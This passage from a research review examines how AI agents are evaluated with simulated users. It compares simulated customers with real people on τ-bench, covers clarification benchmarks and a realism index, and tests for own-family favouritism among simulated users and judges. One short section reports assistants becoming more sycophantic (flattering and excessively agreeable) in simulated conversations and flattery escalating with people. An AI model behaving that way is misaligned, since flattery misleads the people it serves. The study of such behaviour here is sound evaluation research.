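| Benchmark and agent | Complete task | Details deleted, no questions | Details deleted, questions allowed | Runs with a question | Questions in those runs |
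|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MCP-Atlas** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 1.10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 1.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 1.11 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 1.05 |
| **TheAgentCompany** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% | 48% | 1.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 32% | 37% | 18% | 1.06 |
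| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% | 1.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 29% | 35% | 79% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 32% | 36% | 32% | 1.09 |
| **SWE-bench Pro** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% | 1.89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% | 1.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% | 0 |

The first column can be compared directly with the others only for MCP-Atlas, because only MCP-Atlas has exactly one variant for each complete task. There, asking questions recovered between 43 percent (Gemini 3 Flash) and 67 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the loss. Another table in the paper lists Gemini 3 Pro's result with questions as 77 percent instead of 72.

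GPT-5.2 asked the most questions but gained less than half as much per question on MCP-Atlas as the other models. Pu and colleagues treat this as a drawback because each question interrupts a person at work. A language-model judge found fault with GPT-5.2's questions in 97 percent of the runs in which it asked any. The most common fault across all models was putting several questions into one message. ClarEval rewards this as efficient because it counts only turns.

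How often an agent asks depends heavily on what it is told. In LHAW, the system prompt warned agents that the task might lack critical information and that a grader would look for exact answers. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reuses 84 of the variants and reports lower rates on TheAgentCompany: GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of runs (87 percent in LHAW), Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent (79 percent in LHAW) and Gemini 3 Flash in none (32 percent in LHAW). The studies used different selections of tasks, but the warning probably explains much of the difference.

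Pu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the description of the user. Across 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the user was a supervisor waiting to answer and 124 when the user was a busy executive. It passed 64.9 percent of the checks with the supervisor and 56 percent with the executive.

### Missing for which agent?

LHAW classifies variants by how well particular agents guess the missing details, and another agent may guess better. On the 31 outcome-critical variants from SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.2 solved none without asking questions, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45 percent, Gemini 3 Flash 39 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 26 percent. If Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts had decided the classes, nearly half of these variants would have been divergent or benign.

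GPT-5.2 also solved every divergent and every benign variant in this set. The variants were probably sorted using GPT-5.2's own attempts, because the definitions produce scores of 0, 100 and 100 percent for the agent whose attempts are used. If so, its 69 percent score without questions is just the proportion of divergent and benign variants that Pu and colleagues put into the set.

GPT-5.2's gain of 22 points from asking questions, the largest on SWE-bench Pro, is then also hard to interpret. Suppose an agent has a 30 percent chance of solving a variant on each attempt. About a third of the time, it will fail three attempts in a row and the variant will count as outcome-critical. In three more attempts, it has a 66 percent chance of succeeding at least once, even if it asks nothing. Some of GPT-5.2's improvement may therefore be luck, and a second run without questions would help measure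 how much.

The classes were much more reliable on MCP-Atlas. The five models solved 8 to 14 percent of the outcome-critical variants without asking questions, and 52 to 76 percent when they asked them. One likely reason is that the details deleted from MCP-Atlas tasks are harder to infer from context, whereas a code repository contains many clues to what its developers wanted.

Sorting variants by trials is a reasonable way to learn when a given agent needs to ask, provided the trials are repeated with that agent. It is less suitable for a fixed benchmark that will be used on later models. As agents get better at guessing, or see more of the repositories in training, outcome-critical variants will become benign even though the user gives no more information. HiL-Bench has the same weakness, because it also relies on reference models to show that the hidden details are necessary.

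## Simulated users compared with real people, 2026

Few benchmarks built since 2024 came with a comparison of the simulated user and real people doing the same tasks. In 2026, two research groups made this comparison on τ-bench. They replaced the simulated customer with people and kept the agent, database and verifier unchanged, so any difference in the agent's success had to come from the customer or from chance.

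### Eighteen retail tasks

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, used GPT-4o as the agent. They chose this 2024 model because it is older than τ-bench and can't have seen the tasks in training. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, and sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by number of successes, from zero to five. They then picked three tasks from each level and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person did four tasks.

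With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time. With the simulated customer, its average on the same tasks was 50 percent, simply because of how the researchers had picked them. These averages are close, but they conceal larger errors in opposite directions. To capture those, Seshadri and colleagues adapted the expected calibration error, which normally measures whether a forecaster's probabilities match what happens:

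calibration error = Σ *w*ᵢ |*h*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|

Here *h*ᵢ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks of difficulty level *i*, *s*ᵢ is its success rate with the simulated customer, and *w*ᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8 percent of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time, it succeeded with 39.0 percent of people. The calibration error for these two levels is 25.9 points, although the average success rates are close, at 30 percent with the simulated customer and 34.9 percent with people. This is because an overestimate at one level doesn't cancel an underestimate at another. Over all six levels, the calibration error is 15.1 points.

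Some of this pattern would appear even if the simulated customer behaved exactly like a person. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty using the same five simulated runs that they then compared with the human results. If the agent solves a task 30 percent of the time, it will still fail all five runs about one time in six, and the task is then grouped with the hardest at a recorded rate of zero. That rate would rise in any new set of conversations, whoever played the customer. Similarly, lucky runs make some tasks look easier than they are, and their rates would fall. A second set of simulated runs would have shown how large this effect is. The closest substitute in the paper is a run in which the prompt told the simulated customer to be less polite, and 11 of the 18 tasks changed level. The researchers interpret this as sensitivity to the prompt, but some of those tasks would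 probably have changed level anyway.

Luck is unlikely to explain the whole 31-point gap on the hardest tasks, though. If a simulated customer misreads its instructions the same way every time, the agent will fail every time, whereas different people would not all make the same mistake.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with the simulated customer and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault in each. With the simulated customer, they blamed the agent for 48.9 percent of the failures and the customer for 40.0 percent. With people, they blamed the agent for only 24.5 percent and the customer for 62.2 percent. Many of the failures with people therefore came from participants who misunderstood their instructions or followed only part of them. A good agent would catch some of these mistakes, but it couldn't act on a wish the customer never mentioned.

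### Dialect, age and country

The American participants described themselves as White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Most groups in the table had about 40 members.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
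| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6 percent of tasks for Standard American English speakers and 39.4 percent for AAVE speakers. This difference remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among the oldest participants, at nearly 19 percentage points, but the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. The differences between countries were not significant.

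Because dialect and race coincide in this sample, the study can't show whether the agent had trouble with the dialect itself. With AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details (in 39.0 percent of conversations, compared with 25.2 percent), which is consistent with either the agent or the user misunderstanding the other.

Calibration errors for single groups are less reliable than the success rates. Forty people doing four tasks each leave about 27 conversations per level, so chance alone would produce an error of several points. But a single simulated customer cannot match both groups when their results differ by 11 points. Adjusting the customer to each group does not always help. When Seshadri and colleagues gave it an Indian first name and a home in Mumbai, the match with Indian participants improved by 7.9 points. The same treatment for Kenya, with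 a home in Nairobi, made the match 8.6 points worse.

### 451 people and 31 simulated users

The larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, came out in March 2026 and has since been revised. It covers all 165 τ-bench retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Each of three separate groups of US residents, 451 people in all, went through every task once, and 31 language models played the same customers.

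GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6 percent of its conversations with people. It did better when most general-purpose models played the customer, with a success rate as high as 77.8 percent. The researchers explain this by saying that simulated customers are easier to deal with. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0 percent of its turns, compared with 15.3 percent for people, and only 1.0 percent of its turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0 percent for people. The simulated customer in the smaller study was also more polite, using polite words about twice as often as people did.

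Simulated customers also disclose more at the start. In a sample of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43 percent of its words in its first two turns, while people used 32 percent. In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same facts in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person needed eight, partly because the agent failed to verify the person's identity at the first attempt.

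Simulated users and real people also react differently to errors. In one airline task, the customer wanted to discuss a trip from New York to Chicago, but the agent looked at a different booking. The person answered "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one in the meantime. Across all conversations, GPT-4o changed its plan or proposed an alternative in 19.1 percent of turns, compared with 8.4 percent for people. These counts rely on matching words such as "instead" anywhere in the conversation, so they include many turns unrelated to errors.

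### An index of realism

To compare the simulated users, the researchers combined six scores into a User-Sim Index. The first four cover behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives and when, clarification (expressions of doubt, questions), and reaction to errors. Each is an average over several features, such as the share of polite turns. If the feature has the value *m* for the simulated user and *h* for people, its score is

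100 × 2 min(*m*, *h*) / (*m* + *h*)

which is 100 when the two are equal and 0 when only one of them shows the feature at all. For GPT-4o's politeness this gives 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48 out of 100. The fifth score is 100 minus the calibration error in points. The sixth measures how closely the simulated user's answers to a survey about the agent match those of people. The index is the plain average:

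index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + outcome + ratings) / 6

Comparing the three groups of people with each other gives 92.7, a realistic maximum. The table shows this alongside the best simulated user (DeepSeek-V3.1) and three others.

| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Outcome | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
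| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

The index gives all six parts the same weight, although some matter more than others for a benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest style scores, partly because it doesn't write like a hurried customer, but its calibration error of 8.1 points equals the error between one group of people and another. GPT-5.1 scores 13 points higher on the index but has a calibration error of 17.2 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would therefore be better for estimating how often an agent will succeed, while GPT-5.1 might be preferable for training an agent on lifelike messages. The paper advises reporting the parts separately.

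The 15.1 points from *Lost in Simulation* are easier to interpret alongside the human figure. If two groups of people differ by about 8 points, a simulated user can hardly be expected to match real people exactly.

### Ratings and the verifier

After each conversation, the participants answered questions about the agent, and the researchers had GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the experience more generously, giving scores 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed and 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale for willingness to use the agent again. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Simulated users that rate agents this way would overstate how pleasant they are to use.

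The verifier and the participants disagreed even more. Of the conversations that τ-bench's verifier marked as failed, participants judged 70.6 percent successful. Of those it passed, they judged 33 percent unsuccessful or only partly successful. Participants therefore judged conversations successful about as often whether the verifier had passed or failed them.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* attributes this disagreement mainly to the verifier, which can only pass or fail a conversation and so can't distinguish a completed task from a correct refusal. That explains some of the disagreement. When people said that company policy had prevented what they wanted, the verifier had passed the conversation 81 percent of the time. Strictly comparing databases can also reject a solution that would satisfy any customer, and later audits found faults in some of the tasks.

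But a participant sees only the conversation. If the agent says it has sent the refund to the gift card but actually sends it to PayPal, the participant will report a success. If the participant forgets part of the instructions, as some people did in the 2009 trials, and the agent does everything the participant asks for, the participant will be content but the verifier will fail the run. The 70.6 percent figure shows that the verifier doesn't measure satisfaction. Only inspecting each of those runs could settle how many were correct.

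### Underestimates and inflation

Both studies find that the agent does better on average with simulated customers than with real people, by about 5 points in the first study and by up to 14 in the second. They appear to disagree because the first stresses that simulated customers make the agent look worse on the hardest tasks, while the second finds mostly overestimates. The first also finds overestimates on its easier tasks.

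The studies disagree about the hardest tasks at least partly because they define difficulty differently. In the first study, the simulated success rate at the hardest level is zero by definition, so any error there must be an underestimate. The second defines a task's difficulty as the agent's average success across all the simulated users, which is much less affected by chance results with any one user. Taking three tasks from every level also gave the hardest tasks more weight than they have in the full benchmark.

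The agents and the participants also differed. The second group of researchers had GPT-5 screen the conversations and kept only those in which the participant had played the role properly. This screening should have raised the success rate with people, so the inflation might have been larger without it.

### Better prompts and trained user models

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* tested a prompt, based on its own findings, meant to make a simulated user behave more like a person. On 50 tasks, the prompt told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. The share of polite turns fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people on these tasks. But the model now expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

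Another remedy is to train a model specifically to play the user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that models trained to be helpful assistants simulate users poorly, and that better assistants can be worse at it. In one test, a simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and would like to hear the answer. When GPT-4o played the user, it tried to supply the answer in about 61 percent of cases. Naous and colleagues then trained a small model, UserLM-8B, to write the user's side of some 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. It tried to supply the answer in only 6 percent of cases.

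Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o solve 65 maths and programming tasks in conversation with each simulated user. GPT-4o scored 74.6 percent when it also played the user and 57.4 percent when UserLM-8B did. They consider the lower score more realistic, but no real people did these tasks to provide a comparison. UserLM-8B also passed on less of the information the assistant needed (about 76 percent, against 85 percent for GPT-4o) and often invented requirements, such as a function name. These scores don't show whether the assistant failed because the simulated user was lifelike or because that user misrepresented the task.

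UserLM-8B did poorly as a τ-bench customer. Its index is 62.0, well below GPT-4o's 71.2, and it sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. It had learned to follow a general description of what a user wants, but a τ-bench customer has to follow a paragraph of exact conditions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* likewise attributes the low success rates with trained user models to trouble following the role rather than to greater realism. Training can help, however. FriendliAI, a model-hosting company, lists an index of 75.6 for OSim-8B, a later trained user model of the same size.

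### Levels and rankings

People who use simulated users can reply that they only need to know which agent is better, and that an error that shifts every agent's success rate by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. Even *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends simulated users for broad comparisons between models.

The defence works if the error is about the same for every agent. Suppose one agent succeeds with 75 percent of simulated customers and another with 72 percent. If the first depends on long, complete answers and the second copes well with short ones, their success rates with real people might be 60 and 66 percent, and the benchmark would have ranked the worse agent first. Neither τ-bench study can test for this, because each had people talk to only one agent. When the second study repeated some simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the ranking of simulated users by realism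 largely held, but that doesn't show whether simulated users rank agents correctly.

The evidence for simulated users comes from chat assistants. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked on maths problems or on documents such as emails and blog posts, using nine assistants from 2024. GPT-4o then played the same users, and a language model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations. When GPT-4o had only the task and some background, the correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when GPT-4o also had a profile of the person, which included details such as message length, how they gave feedback and, for documents, their preferences. The profile also cut GPT-4o's average message about maths from 90 words to 24, compared with 16 for people.

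These correlations are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about rankings than they seem. Dou and colleagues calculated them over 27 groups, one for each assistant at each level of difficulty or with each type of document. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect only that assistants do worse on hard problems, whether the users are simulated or real. In the document task, people rated seven of the nine assistants about equally, so there was little to rank beyond the two weak ones. The profiles also came from the conversations that the simulated users were meant to reproduce, and the builder of a new benchmark has no such conversations.

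*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a more direct test. 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a Llama assistant without knowing which was which, and ranked them. GPT-4o played each participant from a profile and did the same. Over all participants, the strength of preference for each assistant correlated at 0.98 between people and simulated users, and the overall order of the four was identical. When GPT-4o instead read the human conversations and ranked the assistants from those, the correlation was 0.99, but the top two, which people had barely distinguished, changed places.

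Simulated users did a poor job of predicting individual people's rankings. Kirk and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and averages 0 for random ones. It was 0.11 when the simulated users held their own conversations and 0.22 when they read the human conversations. Between people's own rankings and ratings, it was 0.57. Simulated users that held their own conversations also ranked the assistant listed first as the best 44.9 percent of the time, and the one listed last only 7.2 percent. Because the order was random, this bias evened out over hundreds of participants, which helps explain why the combined ranking was right even though individual judgments were unreliable.

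A bias that favours a particular agent would not even out in this way. A correlation over four assistants can also easily be high when two of them are clearly better than the rest. The simulations in the 2009 trials got one ranking right and another wrong. So simulated users can probably be trusted to separate a good assistant from a much weaker one. For agents that use tools and have to satisfy a verifier, a comparison of simulated users with people across several agents is still missing. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* proposes a smaller version, in which people complete fewer tasks, both easy and hard, and the researchers report whether the ranking holds.

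### Agents change their behaviour

A simulated user can also change the assistant behavior it is supposed to measure. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score the assistants' messages on ten-point scales. With simulated users, the same assistants scored 1.25 points higher than with people for being opinionated, 0.85 higher for being specific and 0.41 higher for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

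The simulated users were far more sycophantic than people, and this changed how the conversation developed. With people, flattery from one side tended to bring more flattery from the other in the next turn, but the assistant became less flattering after a simulated user flattered it. A developer who looked for escalating flattery only in simulated conversations could miss it. These results apply to one fairly simple kind of simulation with GPT-4o, and newer methods may do better.

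### People with somebody else's goal

Participants in both τ-bench studies played the simulated customer, following that customer's instructions on a goal card. Seshadri and colleagues told their participants to complete every request and "not make up information beyond what the instructions provide". One card asks for the most expensive of several skateboards, "because you believe price is quality". A participant who doesn't believe this still has to buy the most expensive one, and can't decide halfway through to keep the old skateboard instead.

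The screening in the larger study reinforces this. GPT-5 checked whether each participant had kept to the character's goals and constraints, and the researchers discarded the conversations that failed this check. This probably excluded participants who lost interest in the task or settled for something else from the human baseline, although real customers do both.

These studies are therefore good evidence of how people word an assigned goal, how much they say at once and how they react when the agent gets it wrong. They don't show how firmly people hold goals of their own. Participants may also have reacted more mildly to errors than they would in real life, since none of them stood to lose a flight or a refund.

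Participants in PRISM-X had more freedom because they chose their own topics within four broad themes, such as something controversial. The simulated users, given the same themes and the participants' profiles, tended to choose general policy debates such as universal basic income and remote work. Some subjects came up only in the real participants' conversations, including abortion, British immigration and events too recent to be in GPT-4o's training data.

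Shopping by one's own taste gives a similar result. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus for things like a waterproof hiking jacket under $200, and to put an item in the basket if they liked it. Simulated twins, given detailed profiles of the same people, then did the same shopping. The twins matched the people well on whether to buy, but nearly everyone bought something, so this was easy to get right. Person and twin chose the same product in only 1.3 percent of cases. The shoppers didn't repeat the task, so nobody knows how often they would have chosen the same product again.

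## When the simulated user and the agent share a model family

GPT-5.4 had the highest proactivity score in π-Bench, where it also simulated the users and judged the open-ended work. Its score could therefore include an own-family effect, which is the change in an agent's score when the simulated user or judge is a model from the same developer. Because this effect doesn't apply equally to all agents, it can put the wrong agent first.

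### Where favouritism could come from

A simulated user might better understand questions from an agent in its own model family. ClarEval's table missed phrases like "data hygiene" for null values, but a language model that tends to write that way might understand them. The agent would then learn more of the hidden intent without asking a better question.

The two models might also make the same guesses. If the simulated user's instructions don't mention the colour of a spreadsheet's headers and both models would pick blue, the agent can pick blue without asking and the simulated user won't complain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers indirect support. On multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer more often if they had the same developer or base architecture. Writing out the intent in full removes most of the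 agent's advantage, unless a model from the agent's family writes it. The task itself may then favour the agent, because the model that wrote it words requests and chooses tools much as the agent does.

There is direct evidence for the last possibility, that a judge prefers work that resembles its own. In a test of agents that handle customer complaints, *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) put four judges' scores on a common scale and found that each judge gave its largest relative advantage to its own model family. But as *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, a judge may score its own family highly because the work is good. A fair test therefore needs an independent opinion of the same work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how judges ranked their own medical conversations with how outside judges ranked them. All 32 estimates, for eight models at four conversation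 lengths, showed self-preference, though not all were statistically clear. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of this kind.

### The crossed test

Suppose agent A does better when a model from its own family plays the user. That model may simply be an easy customer for every agent. Or suppose A beats agent B when A's family plays the user. A may simply be the better agent. To rule out both explanations, experimenters can run both agents with both simulated users and compare the gaps. If *s*(A, B) is the success rate of agent A with a simulated user from B's family, then

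combined own-family effect = [*s*(A, A) − *s*(B, A)] − [*s*(A, B) − *s*(B, B)]

The first bracket is A's lead over B with A's family as the user, and the second is A's lead with B's family as the user. If A's lead is the same in both cases, the result is zero, even if one simulated user is much easier than the other. A positive result means each agent did relatively better with its own family. The formula adds the two agents' own-family effects together, so it can't show which of them benefited. A simulated user from a third family can help separate the two effects, if it treats both agents alike.

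In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with three models in every role. Their test includes 38 consultations on subjects such as law, finance and data analysis, in which the user starts with a vague request and reveals the important facts only when the agent asks. A judge scores both the agent's questions and its final answer. Claude Opus 4.6 normally plays both the user and the judge. They replaced it in both roles at once, first with Gemini 3.1 Pro and then with GPT-5.4, and repeated all the conversations for three agents. A task counts as solved only if the agent passes all three attempts.

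| Agent | Claude as user and judge | Gemini as user and judge | GPT as user and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% (26 tasks) | 63.2% (24) | 50.0% (19) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8% (25) | 57.9% (22) | 34.2% (13) |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.5% (23) | 55.3% (21) | 47.4% (18) |

Each of the 38 tasks is worth 2.6 percentage points, so the numbers of tasks can be calculated from the percentages. The next table shows the results of the crossed test for each pair of agents, in percentage points. The last column gives the lead when the remaining family plays the user and judge.

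| Agents | First agent's lead, own family in both roles | First agent's lead, second agent's family | Combined own-family effect | First agent's lead, third family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 7.9 | 2.6 | +5.3 | 7.9 |
| Claude and Gemini | 2.6 | 5.3 | −2.6 | 15.8 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.6 | −13.2 | +15.8 | 5.3 |

Ye and colleagues tested for favouritism differently. They reasoned that a bias towards Claude would make its lead over the runner-up largest when Claude also played the user and judge. The lead was 2.6 points with Claude in both roles, 2.6 with GPT and 5.3 with Gemini, so they found no sign of such a bias. But the runner-up was Gemini in the first two cases and GPT in the third, so the test compares leads over different rivals. Claude's lead over GPT shrinks from three tasks to one when GPT replaces Claude as user and judge, which is consistent with an own-family effect.

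Claude may not have benefited from having its own family play the user and judge. It led GPT by three tasks in that setting and by the same margin when Gemini played both roles. The gap changed only when GPT took over. The shift was larger for Gemini, which led GPT by one or two tasks when Claude or Gemini played the user and judge but trailed by five when GPT did. Ye and colleagues conclude that own-family effects are measurable but differ in sign, since GPT lost less ground than the others under its own family and Gemini lost slightly more.

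"Measurable" overstates what such a small test can show. Gemini's disadvantage under its own family is a difference of one task. The 15.8-point figure for Gemini and GPT is also uncertain. Its standard error would be about 16 points if the four scores behind it were independent, though using the same tasks throughout should reduce this somewhat. Most of the effect comes from Gemini's fall to 13 tasks, which GPT may have caused by answering Gemini's questions unhelpfully or judging its work harshly, rather than by favouring itself. The complaint-handling judges also favoured some other families and marked down others, so a third family is not necessarily neutral.

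The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because Ye and colleagues changed the simulated user and the judge together. They did so because rescoring old transcripts with a new judge wouldn't reveal anything the simulated user had done to favour an agent. Rescoring would still show how much of the effect comes from judging, and running new conversations with only the simulated user replaced would show how much comes from the simulated user.

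### Changing only the simulated user

In the best-known swap of simulated users, Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks in τ-bench and had four models play the customer, with three runs each. The agent's success rate was 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8 percent with GPT-4o, 71.3 percent with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This range of nearly nine points is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard. But with only one agent, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a shared model family. GPT-4o had no obvious advantage with itself as the customer, but if GPT-4o is a difficult customer, that could have hidden an advantage. Seshadri and colleagues could not tell whether the agent did best with Claude Sonnet 4.5 because that model was a more capable customer or because it had seen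 the tasks in training.

They also suggest that scores may be more stable when agent and customer are closely matched, since the standard deviation was 1.2 points with GPT-4o as the customer and 3.3 with Claude Sonnet 3.7. But three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and it was only 1.9 points with Kimi, which is from another developer.

*UserProxyBench* made a similar comparison with newer models. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the average success rate over four kinds of customer-service task ranged from 64.4 to 79.6 percent across seven simulated users. It was lowest with GPT-5.4 mini, which is from the agent's own family, and highest with Gemini 3.5 Flash. But GPT-5.4 mini also broke its instructions more often than any other simulated user, which could easily outweigh any advantage from sharing a model family.

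Programming has a crossed test that changes only the simulated user. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 75 tasks from a simulated developer who reveals the requirements gradually. They ran every agent once with Claude Opus 4.7 as the developer and once with GPT-5.5. Agents are scored on the original tasks' unit tests and grading criteria, so the simulated developer's opinion of the work doesn't affect the score.

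| Agent | Claude Opus 4.7 as user | GPT-5.5 as user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.7% | 30.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.0% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.7% | 14.7% |

Claude Opus 4.8 trailed GPT-5.5 by two tasks with the Claude user and led it by five with the GPT user. The combined own-family effect is −9.3 points, so each agent did relatively better with the other's family. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of Opus 4.8, the effect is about +1 point. These results don't support the idea that a family's models work best together, but with one run per condition, they could not rule out a moderate advantage. Even after Raghavendra and colleagues pooled both runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for each of these three agents was at least 12 points wide.

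The two simulated developers also behaved very differently. GPT-5.5 inspected most agents' files four to five times as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did, and it revealed the requirements over more turns. Raghavendra and colleagues think this improved the agents' work by giving them more complete requirements. That would explain the gains of Opus 4.8 and Gemini, but contact with the user increased just as much for the agents GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, which gained nothing. If some agents benefit more than others from a patient, critical user, a crossed test will also pick up that difference, which can look like a family effect even if it has nothing to do with shared origin.

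### A simulated user that keeps the score

The clearest case of favouritism comes from *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test with no verifier. It measures how well models comfort people, repair trust, build rapport or hold a boundary under pressure. The simulated user is also the judge, because the score depends on the final values of two numbers it updates after each reply, one for its negative emotion and one for its relationship with the agent. The score is 0 if nothing has changed, 100 if both numbers reach the target for that scenario and −100 if the conversation breaks down completely.

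Zhu and colleagues tested 15 models on 213 scenarios, once with Qwen3-Max as the simulated user and once with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They also collected more than 4,000 judgments from people who talked to two unnamed models in the same scenario and chose the better one.

| Agent | Qwen3-Max as user | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 20.6 (3rd) | 14.8 (11th) | 8th |
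| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4 (10th) | 23.3 (2nd) | 9th |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 17.9 (7th) | 19.9 (6th) | 6th |

People rated Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost equally as agents, but each scored far higher than the other when the same model also played the user. The crossed test gives a difference of 14.7 points, whereas less than 10 points separate the first and twelfth models when Qwen3-Max plays the user. This is much stronger evidence than the Claw-Eval figures because it covers 213 scenarios and includes human ratings of both agents.

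The advantage did not extend to the rest of the family. Qwen3.6-Max-Preview scored slightly lower with Qwen3-Max as the user than with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and two smaller Qwen models gained little or nothing. In this test, then, sharing a developer was harmless, and the problem came from using the same model as both user and agent. A benchmark could avoid that by always using different models for the two roles, though other families' models may resemble each other more than Qwen's do.

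The rankings from the two simulated users correlated at 0.93 after Zhu and colleagues removed the two self-scored models. With all 15 models included, the published ranks give a correlation of only about 0.70. Two agents' scores can therefore make a benchmark look much less reliable than it is for the other 13.

### Tasks written by the agent's relatives

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do better on tasks that models from their own family helped create. Language models from several families explored real online tools, and other models turned their successful runs into tasks. Fixed rules were then used to check whether an agent had produced the required effects, such as retrieving a year of share prices. There was no simulated user or judge, so any such advantage could come only from the tasks.

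The test covered 24 agents and 750 tasks, and 17 of the agents belonged to families that had written some of them. On average, these agents did 0.5 points better on their own family's tasks than on the rest. The average conceals some very large differences:

| Agent | Own family's tasks | Other tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 52.2% | 24.0% | +28.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.9% | 46.4% | +25.5 |
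| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 41.8% | −18.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 24.0% | 43.0% | −19.0 |

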